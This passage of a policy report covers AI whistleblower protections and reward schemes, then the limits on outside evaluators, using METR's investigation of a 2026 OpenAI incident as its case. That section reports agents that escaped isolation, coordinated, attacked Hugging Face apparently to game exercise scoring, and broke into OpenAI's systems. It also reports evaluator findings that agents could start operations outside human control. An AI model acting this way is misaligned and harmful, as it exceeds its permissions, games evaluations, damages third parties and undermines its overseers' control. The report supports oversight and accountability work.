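Protection before August 2026 was uncertain. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission held that the directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until then. The non-profit AIWI disagreed in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the directive already covered product safety.

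### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. AIWI, which had advised on the tool's policies, called it the world's first official channel for AI whistleblowers. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models or of other AI systems that the office supervises. As the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains, they can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are.

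The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the reporter within 14 working days whether it can handle the case. It aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Three staff members receive all reports, according to AIWI.

The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports or investigations. The directive requires member states to send the Commission such figures every year if they have them, but it does not require the AI Office to do so. Regular figures would help workers judge whether a report is likely to lead to action.

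### A test: confidential findings sent to a private evaluator

OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 raised the question of whether employees may share safety information with private evaluators. Suppose an employee of a frontier developer works in an EU country whose law follows the directive exactly. Her confidential tests show that thieves could easily copy the weights of a powerful model that the company already sells in Europe. She sends the results to a friend at a private evaluator, and the company fires her.

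She meets most of the conditions for protection. She learned of the problem at work and has good reason to think it breaks the law. Koivula and Koch's guide for AI whistleblowers uses inadequate cybersecurity in such a model as an example of a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act.

The directive protects internal reports, reports to authorities and public disclosures. The non-profit evaluator she told is neither part of her company nor an authority, so her message could be protected only as a public disclosure. The directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain, which a confidential message to one organisation does not do. If a court followed that definition strictly, she would have no protection. But the recitals mention disclosure to civil society organisations alongside disclosure to the media, so a court might treat her message as a public disclosure. She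 would then have to meet one of the conditions for going public.

The answer could be different in three situations:

- **The company had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel.** The directive allows outside organisations, including auditors, to do this. Her message would then count as an internal report.
- **Her friend was helping her prepare a report to the authorities.** He might qualify as a facilitator if he helped in confidence and in a work-related context. The directive would then protect him from retaliation, but it does not clearly state that she may show him confidential documents.
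- **The danger was imminent or manifest.** If a court treated the message as a public disclosure, this could be enough.

The directive would protect her if she sent the same findings to the AI Office, because it treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority. She would not have to tell her employer first. Her NDA would not matter if she reasonably thought the findings were necessary to reveal the breach. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to help it monitor the systems it supervises, so a private evaluator might still examine the problem on its behalf.

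Going to the press is riskier. If she reported to the AI Office on 1 September and it took no appropriate action, she could normally go to a newspaper in early December, or in March if the case justified the longer limit. She might not have to wait if she could show that a theft was a real and immediate possibility. A company cannot take back stolen weights, so the damage would be irreversible. Even then, her immunity would cover only what she reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach, which is unlikely to include instructions for exploiting the flaw. Some countries also have press freedom laws that protect people who speak to journalists, and the directive leaves those laws in place.

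### Gaps in the directive's coverage

The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, so a worker who warns of a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. This gap is serious for frontier AI because the AI Act as passed in 2024 does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, according to the text in ETO AGORA. An employee who finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers may therefore have no breach of the act to report. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive will cover risks from models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 does protect some warnings about dangers that break no law.

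Most staff at American developers also fall outside the directive. AIWI notes that an employee in California may use the AI Office's tool but gets no European protection from retaliation. SB 53 does not protect such a report either, because its list of recipients includes no foreign regulators. The employee would have to rely mainly on the office keeping her identity secret. However, Koivula and Koch write that a person who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is protected.

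Neither the directive nor the AI Office offers whistleblowers a general reward. Member states may provide financial help during legal proceedings, but this only reduces the cost of reporting. They could add their own rewards, since the directive permits more generous national rules and protects whistleblowers regardless of motive.

### How member states apply the directive

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to pass the necessary laws, and only Malta, Portugal and Sweden did so in time. The Commission opened proceedings against the other 24 and later took six of them to the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024) reviews the laws of the 24 countries that had declared their work complete by the end of 2023. Many of the faults it identifies could affect the employee in the test.

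| Fault in national law | Number of countries | Possible effect on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Workers must report internally first, except in certain circumstances | Several | She loses protection by going straight to the AI Office |
| No explicit protection for reports to EU institutions | Some | Her report to the AI Office may not count |
| The reporter's motives appear to matter | A few | The company can argue that she acted out of resentment |
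| Extra conditions or exceptions for immunity from NDA claims | Several | The company can sue her over the disclosure |
| More for the worker to prove before the burden shifts | Several | She needs initial evidence that her report led to the dismissal |
| Penalties too low to deter, or vaguely defined offences | Several | The company risks little by punishing her |

Several countries had also failed to update their laws when the EU added new acts to the directive's list, so national laws that list the EU acts they cover may still omit the AI Act. A court would then have to decide whether Article 87 fills the gap. Most countries went further than the directive required, though, and a few protect reports of any breach of EU law. AI workers in those few countries may have had protection before August 2026.

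The Commission's review compared the wording of the laws but did not examine how they worked in practice, so it cannot show how often whistleblowers win. By April 2026 all 27 countries had passed laws, but none fully complied, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission had secured fines for lateness but had not yet acted against countries over the content of their laws. Workers cannot easily correct these faults, because EU law does not normally let them enforce a directive directly against a private employer. An AI worker who plans to report should therefore check her own country's law first, even if the directive clearly protects her.

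## A whistleblower office for AI: rewards, anonymity and advice

The EU's AI Office takes reports from people inside AI companies but pays them nothing. Beri and Baker propose a government office that would also offer money, protection and advice. Its staff would receive and investigate reports of suspected wrongdoing from across the AI industry. Governments could use it to enforce their own AI laws, American limits on chip exports and future international agreements.

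*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways states could check that other states keep such agreements. The technical methods, such as devices that intercept data passing between AI chips, still need a lot of research. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, so a government could start one soon. It is unclear how well this would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

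### What 30 known cases can show

Beri and Baker wanted to know what makes people come forward and what deters them. They drew their 30 cases from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers. They typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, their motives, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how they reported it. They marked a field as unclear if the evidence was thin.

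| Finding | Cases out of 30 | Possible further cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 17 | 3 |
| Harassment | 8 | 3 |
| Unjust dismissal | 6 | 3 |
| Death threats | 4 | 3 |
| Moral motive | 26 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 9 |
| Financial motive | 8 | 0 |
| Wish for protection or anonymity | 8 | 3 |
| Deterred by possible loss of social standing | 14 | 9 |
| Deterred by possible retaliation | 13 | 12 |
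| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 13 |

Only four of the 30 used an official process that could have paid them, so the low count for financial motives does not show that money is a weak incentive. The order in which people reported matters more for the design of an office. Half first went to someone inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually told an outsider. Many people who contact a government office will therefore have already complained to their employer, and anonymity will come too late to hide their identity.

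Only four whistleblowers in the sample sought anonymity, and two of those later lost it. Whistleblowers in general probably seek anonymity more often, since those who stay anonymous seldom become famous. The sample could also overstate the rate of retaliation if journalists are more likely to cover cases that involve it. Suppose 100 people report wrongdoing and their employers retaliate against 30 of them. If journalists write about 15 of those 30 but only 10 of the other 70, then 60% of the cases they cover involve retaliation, twice the true rate.

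Because the sample leaves out people who stayed silent, Beri and Baker cannot show that a reward or a promise of anonymity would have changed anyone's mind. At least 17 of the cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, and 13 involved governments, so the sample may not represent frontier developers well.

### The ten recommendations

Beri and Baker base their recommendations partly on these cases and partly on economic research and existing programmes:

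1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty that results from their tip.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.
3. Prohibit retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection when somebody threatens violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
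7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding an advice body that helps people work out whether they have reasonable cause to report.

Unless the penalty is very large, they suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the 30% maximum that American financial regulators offer, because AI specialists may give up lucrative careers. But the reward must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the penalty, collect the larger reward and share the profit.

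The tenth recommendation would cost little and could help many people. Beri and Baker have the impression that whistleblowers are often too distressed to make good decisions, and breaches of AI rules can be hard to recognise. An adviser could tell an engineer that her evidence was too weak, or that the law would not protect her if she sent it to the person she had chosen.

### The SEC programme as a model

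The SEC has paid whistleblowers since the Dodd-Frank Act created its reward programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the main rules. To qualify, a whistleblower must volunteer original information before the agency asks her about the subject, and the information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. She then receives 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. If several people qualify, they share that percentage.

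If the SEC collects $10 million, a whistleblower can expect between $1 million and $3 million. She would probably get the full $3 million, because the agency presumes the maximum for awards of up to $5 million unless she took part in the wrongdoing, waited unreasonably long to report it or interfered with her company's own reporting system. If the penalties come to $900,000, she gets nothing. In 2025 one whistleblower was granted an award but received no money, because the SEC had not collected any.

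The SEC pays whistleblowers from a fund of penalties collected from people and companies that break securities law, so the programme does not use taxes that could pay for schools or hospitals.

A whistleblower can report to the SEC anonymously if she files through a lawyer, who verifies her identity and submits the tip. The SEC learns her name only when it needs to confirm that it can pay her, so her name stays out of most of the agency's files. But she has to find a lawyer before she reports, which is hard for someone with a small case.

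The programme had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by September 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Annual awards fell from $600 million in the 2023 fiscal year to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025 (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026). They rose to more than $158 million, across 65 awards, in the year to September 2026 (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026).

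Of the $88 million that the SEC had awarded to whistleblowers by August 2026, nearly 90% went to three people, and 14 others received less than $500,000 each. Future awards may shrink because penalties have fallen. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 SEC enforcement actions and about $1.1 billion in monetary relief for the 2026 fiscal year, a further decline. An AI office with the same design would have the same weakness, because if a government lost interest in penalising AI companies, it would also stop paying the people who report them.

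Sorting tips is a large task. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, 12,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 48 people. It can bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 staff handle the tips. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, but it would need people who could judge whether a strange test result was dangerous, and frontier developers pay such people very well.

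### Whether rewards bring good tips or weak ones

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who exposes fraud at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, then removed smaller companies and weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. They used news articles, about 800 per case, to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

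In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare employees are more likely to qualify. Employees in the sample who won such cases collected $46.7 million on average.

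Healthcare workers may also see fraud more easily, for example when a manager tells them to submit false bills. Dyck and colleagues adjusted for differences between industries, but such a comparison cannot fully separate the effect of financial rewards from the effect of the type of work. They found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection from retaliation made employees more likely to expose fraud. That could mean legal protection achieves little without a reward, but the sample ended only two years after Congress passed the act.

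A later study comes closer to an experiment. American appeals courts make rulings that bind the lower courts in their own regions, and three such rulings increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, used more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 to compare changes in those regions with changes elsewhere. After the rulings:

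- Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits.
- The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit.
- The share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%.

If higher rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, the last two figures should have fallen. But the results do not show that most claims are good. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, a 2019 version of the research by Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, reported that only 30% of the suits settled, which raised the concern that many had no merit. Both findings can be true, because the additional suits may be slightly better than the usual ones even if most suits fail.

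The process for handling claims also affects their quality. Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* uses a mathematical model to compare a system in which whistleblowers go to court themselves with one in which they send tips to an agency. A lawsuit takes time and money, which discourages people with poor evidence, whereas anyone can send an agency a tip. For AI, however, lawsuits would have a serious drawback, because court papers could expose details of a model or its security.

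Rewards may also deter wrongdoing before anyone reports it. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* summarises research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, who compared companies' fraud-risk scores before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. Scores fell by up to 22% at companies that had not previously faced state whistleblower laws. The scores estimate risk and do not count actual frauds, but they capture deterrence, which a count of tips would miss.

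### What happens to people who report

Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of named employee whistleblowers said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey and colleagues point out that this figure, often cited as evidence that whistleblowing ruins careers, is based on only 17 people. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee had not come forward by name.

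Retaliation was also common in the much larger sample of False Claims Act suits. In more than a third of cases, employees reported that the company had fired them, and in about 16% they reported harassment. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These figures rest on the employees' own claims in lawsuits, which gave them a reason to describe their treatment as harshly as the facts allowed.

Dey and colleagues then used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and a similar age who had held similar jobs. Over the next ten years, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years.

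An AI engineer could not rely on the same result. For someone earning $557,000, the median that Anthropic's engineers report, an 8.6% loss would be about $48,000 a year, and $140,000 would cover less than three years of that loss. Dey and colleagues also estimated income from the typical earnings in each person's neighbourhood, so their method would miss the loss if someone gave up valuable equity but stayed in the same house.

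### Dangers that carry no fine

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine works well for fraud, where the law is clear and the sums are large. But many of the harms people fear from AI would lead to a small fine or none. The table applies the SEC's percentages to four reports, of which only the first could earn a reward today.

| Report | Possible penalty | Reward at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A developer misled investors about a model's safety | $20 million (invented figure) | $2 million to $6 million |
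| A large developer broke its published safety framework once, in breach of California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million | Up to $100,000 to $300,000 |
| A developer with $5 billion in revenue broke the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Up to $150 million, or 3% of revenue | Up to $15 million to $45 million |
| An unreleased model deceives its testers, and the developer has broken no law | None | Nothing |

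The Californian penalty would not meet the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million. European penalties are large enough to pay for generous rewards, but the EU offers none. In a country with low penalties, copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little unless lawmakers also raised the penalties, which is Beri and Baker's second recommendation.

The most valuable AI warning would come before anyone was harmed, but regulators usually impose their largest fines after a disaster. An employee who reports a faulty safeguard in time for the company to fix it may prevent the disaster that would have earned her a large reward. She would earn more by waiting, although the SEC discourages this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in 2025.

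### Other ways to pay

A government could pay a fixed sum for a report that independent experts judged both accurate and important, even if the company had broken no law. It could raise the money through a levy on frontier developers. A smaller but more certain payment might be as effective as a large award. A 90% chance of $300,000 is worth the same on average as a 30% chance of $900,000, and people who depend on their salary would usually prefer the first. Deciding which warnings deserve payment is hard, because if a company cancels a release after a warning, nobody can be sure that the model would have caused harm.

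Income insurance would pay someone who lost her job after making a reasonable report. Because it only compensates for a loss, it gives people less reason to exaggerate. But if a policy replaced only a year's salary, the employee in the simple model of the decision to report would still lose $1,200,000 in equity. An insurer would also have to guard against workers who report because they expect to lose their jobs anyway, perhaps by requiring an outside expert to confirm that the concern was reasonable.

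A legal defence fund would pay for lawyers when a company dismissed or sued a whistleblower. It would be the cheapest of the three options, since the amount of one large SEC award could fund dozens of cases. It would most help employees whom the law already protects but who cannot afford a lawyer. It could do little for someone who disclosed a dangerous but legal practice to a recipient not covered by the law.

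### The case against paying at all

Most whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample acted at least partly for moral reasons, and payment could weaken such motives. An employee who would have reported out of duty might hesitate if she expected her colleagues to assume she did it for the money. Beri and Baker call the experimental evidence on this effect conflicting but conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the costs. The company's lawyer could also tell a jury that a paid witness had a reason to lie.

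Companies argue that rewards lead employees to bypass internal channels, where a manager might have fixed the problem quickly. The law firm Akin Gump's *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs* proposes changing the False Claims Act to limit awards to 10% for people who sue without first reporting internally. Dey and colleagues found no drop in internal reporting when rewards rose, which weakens the argument for such a limit. The SEC takes a milder approach and may increase an award if the whistleblower used the company's internal reporting system.

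The strongest objection to paying AI whistleblowers concerns security. A reward of millions of dollars could tempt employees to copy confidential files in case they turned out to be valuable, and each copy could be stolen. A developer might respond by letting fewer people see its test results, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. An office could reduce this risk by paying for a description of the problem and then using its legal powers to get the files from the company.

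Rewards therefore seem most useful for clear breaches with large penalties, such as fraud or chip smuggling. When a danger is not illegal, insurance and legal help would remove much of the cost of reporting it without creating a market in AI companies' secrets.

### Help that AI insiders can get now

Several private groups already offer some of the help that Beri and Baker want from a government office. AIWI, the non-profit that wants Congress to strengthen the federal whistleblower bill, created an advice service called Third Opinion. An insider sends a question through an anonymous tool, leaving out confidential details, and AIWI looks for independent experts who can answer it. For example, someone who noticed that a model's reasoning was becoming harder to read could ask whether this was a known danger without revealing how the model worked. But without the confidential details, which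 may matter most, the experts can only answer in general terms.

Psst, another non-profit, built an encrypted "digital safe" where technology workers can leave information. Its lawyers can then look for other workers with the same concern. This could help someone who is afraid to act alone, because it is harder for a company to single out one person when several report together. The Signals Network supports selected whistleblowers with lawyers, psychological care and temporary housing. Whistleblower Aid provides legal representation, and its clients have included Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021.

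A lawyer is usually the safest first contact, because lawyers have a duty to keep what clients tell them confidential. Since 2016 American law has also protected people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection may not cover an employee worried about a model that is dangerous but legal. Some lawyers charge nothing unless the client wins, but they have little reason to take a case with no prospect of a reward or damages.

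Encrypted messages and anonymous websites hide a conversation from outsiders while it travels over the internet, but they do not protect what remains on a phone. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers the company later dismissed to unlock their phones. Employers can often monitor work laptops and see who opened a document, so advisers generally tell insiders to use a personal device and not to copy files before speaking to a lawyer.

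None of these groups can demand documents from a company, order it to take an employee back or replace her lost equity. The law may not protect her if she gives them confidential information, unless she is seeking legal advice. Many depend on donations, and a retaliation case can last for years, so she should ask at the start how long they could support her.

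## METR's six days at OpenAI: evaluators who depend on the developer for access

Like the private groups that help insiders, outside evaluators have no power to demand documents from an AI company, so they see only what the developer lets them see. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows this dependence in unusual detail because the investigators published the terms they had accepted.

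In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models through hacking exercises when about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility on 21 July and gave outside investigators access eight days later.

### The terms of the investigation

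According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. The plan was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

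METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement limited them to seven questions, such as which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six of the seven resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the last, on whether the hacking exercises themselves had contributed to the misbehaviour. These subjects were out of scope:

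- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also cut off its own researchers' access to this model.

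The return visits made the evidence much more complete. By the end of the first visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. On 3 August they asked for broader data. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take too long and chose to proceed with the existing data. A check during the second visit suggested that the 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, and OpenAI's own check found that they covered about 30%. The company then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

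OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators tried to mark each gap with wording that both sides accepted. If the two sides could not agree on how to describe an important redaction, METR could say so in a statement at the front of the public report. The published statement mentions no such disagreement. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the gaps marked in the text. Readers cannot verify this because they cannot see what OpenAI removed.

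OpenAI also commented on drafts of METR's report, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Fortune (2026) reports that the two came out on the same day, at 91 and 37 pages.

### Using an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's models

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. If the average was two million, a person reading full-time would need about 65 years to finish all 1,300. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

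The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious, and when the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern. METR found no case of deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. It judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's mistakes.

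More time would have helped only a little because there was so much text. A better check would be to repeat part of the analysis with a model from another developer. OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's premises.

### Four levers over an evaluator

A developer can influence an evaluator by controlling access to its offices and data, the scope of the work, approval of the text and future invitations. The table separates what METR documented from what a suspicious reader might infer.

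| Lever | Documented by METR | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | OpenAI decided when the investigators could come and which data they received | OpenAI would have shut them out if their questions had become awkward |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and added a question, and the agreement excluded all other questions | OpenAI chose the limits to hide worse episodes |
| Approval of the text | OpenAI could redact non-public information and commented on tone | Its comments made the findings milder |
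| Another invitation | Concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of the investigators' decisions | OpenAI would have punished a harsh report by not inviting METR again |

The evidence for the inferences is mixed. OpenAI let the investigators back in after they had submitted drafts that described serious gaps in the data, which counts against the first inference. OpenAI explained the dates that set the scope by saying that an agent first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. These are sensible limits for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but they do not explain why nobody outside the company examined the break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

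Only the investigators and OpenAI know how much the comments on tone mattered. Comparing the first draft with the published version would settle the question, and METR could publish the comparison with the confidential passages removed.

The fourth lever is the hardest to observe because it needs no action by the developer. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a damaging report might lead developers to keep outsiders from investigating future incidents, and this affected judgement calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI threatened them, but they were still under pressure. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers cannot tell which sentences the pressure affected.

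The investigators had some influence, because the agreement let them describe its terms and they could point out what was missing. After METR warned in a draft report that it might have missed important events, OpenAI collected the fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI may have wanted a better investigation, but it also faced the prospect of METR reporting publicly that the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

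### Criticism of the terms and METR's reply

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read the records (Fortune, 2026).

The comparison is fair about the time but less fair about the evidence, since OpenAI says it encrypted and deactivated the main model, which is not the same as destroying it. Some earlier evidence was gone, however. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal software that agents had been using to leave messages, which erased those messages. The replacement was part of a security response and came before the attack, so it does not suggest a cover-up. But the investigators could not read the messages, and they saw only one transcript from before the replacement, which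 OpenAI shared at their request.

Other researchers soon found nearly 20,000 posts, outside the investigation's narrow scope, on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited the discovery and asked why OpenAI had provided data for only a limited period, and whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. METR's timeline shows that OpenAI first declined the request for broader data and later met most of a revised one, which partly answers the second question. METR had also noted that several OpenAI researchers described improvised message boards dating back to at least May. But the question that mattered most to the public may be whether July was part of a pattern, and the agreement prevented the investigators from pursuing it.

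METR replied to this kind of criticism in advance. Its investigators said it was very valuable to involve independent researchers early, while the company was still working out what had happened. They thanked OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and letting them question nine researchers, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. No law had forced OpenAI to cooperate. If it had refused, the public would have had only the company's own account, and the investigators might have had to wait months for a court or a congressional committee to obtain the records.

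This is a good argument for accepting the invitation but a weaker one for calling the terms a precedent, since the next developer could offer the same six days and cite METR's praise. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the higher standard METR itself proposes, under which outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but poor evidence of why they did it or how often such things happen.

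### METR's other reviews

METR has worked under several other arrangements, which differ most in who controls the text of its reports. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its 2025 report on the company's GPT-5 model. A term like this lets the developer block a report with unfavorable findings, leaving the evaluator to soften them until the company agrees or publish nothing. Outsiders may not be able to tell which reports the company refused.

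METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and examine confidential evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report. METR said when it announced the results that each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside human control, but could not have made those operations hard to stop.

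Assessing four companies together also weakens the fourth lever. A developer can expect to turn down a private, one-off review without anyone noticing, but people will notice if it refuses to take part next time and its competitors agree.

A company's power to withhold evidence is less harmful if the evaluator can see that evidence. When Anthropic published a report in early 2026 on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, it gave METR the unredacted version. METR (2026) judged the redactions against four criteria and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. The public still could not read the redacted passages, but it had an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to redact them.

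METR used such access to criticise Anthropic in its review of the company's August risk report, which METR dates 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

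This review is the best evidence that METR can depend on a company for access and still criticise it. It also shows how much confidential access can add, because the public evidence alone would have left too favourable an impression. But outsiders cannot check the examples. If Anthropic disputed METR's reading of them, readers would have to choose between two accounts they could not verify.

OpenAI also kept working with METR after the August report. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and a Redwood employee tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. This makes it less likely that OpenAI punishes unwelcome findings by ending the relationship, but it doesn't show what would happen after a report that delayed a profitable model.

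METR depends on developers more for access than for money. Donations fund its work, and in August 2026 it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflicts it cannot remove.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that its only authority over Anthropic is what the company chooses to give it and can take back.

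The October review came after this criticism and weakens the suggestion that social ties keep METR quiet. The point about authority still stands, because METR could call Anthropic's report inadequate but could not make the company write a better one or delay a model.

### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more than short visits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of them ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how the company trained its models. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,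 in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The case for embedding evaluators is that many dangers arise long before a model is released. Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

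On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR's critical review appeared five days later, although METR had probably done most of the work before the announcement.

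OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses the inner workings of models).

| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six METR employees use company equipment and workspace |
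| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
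| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

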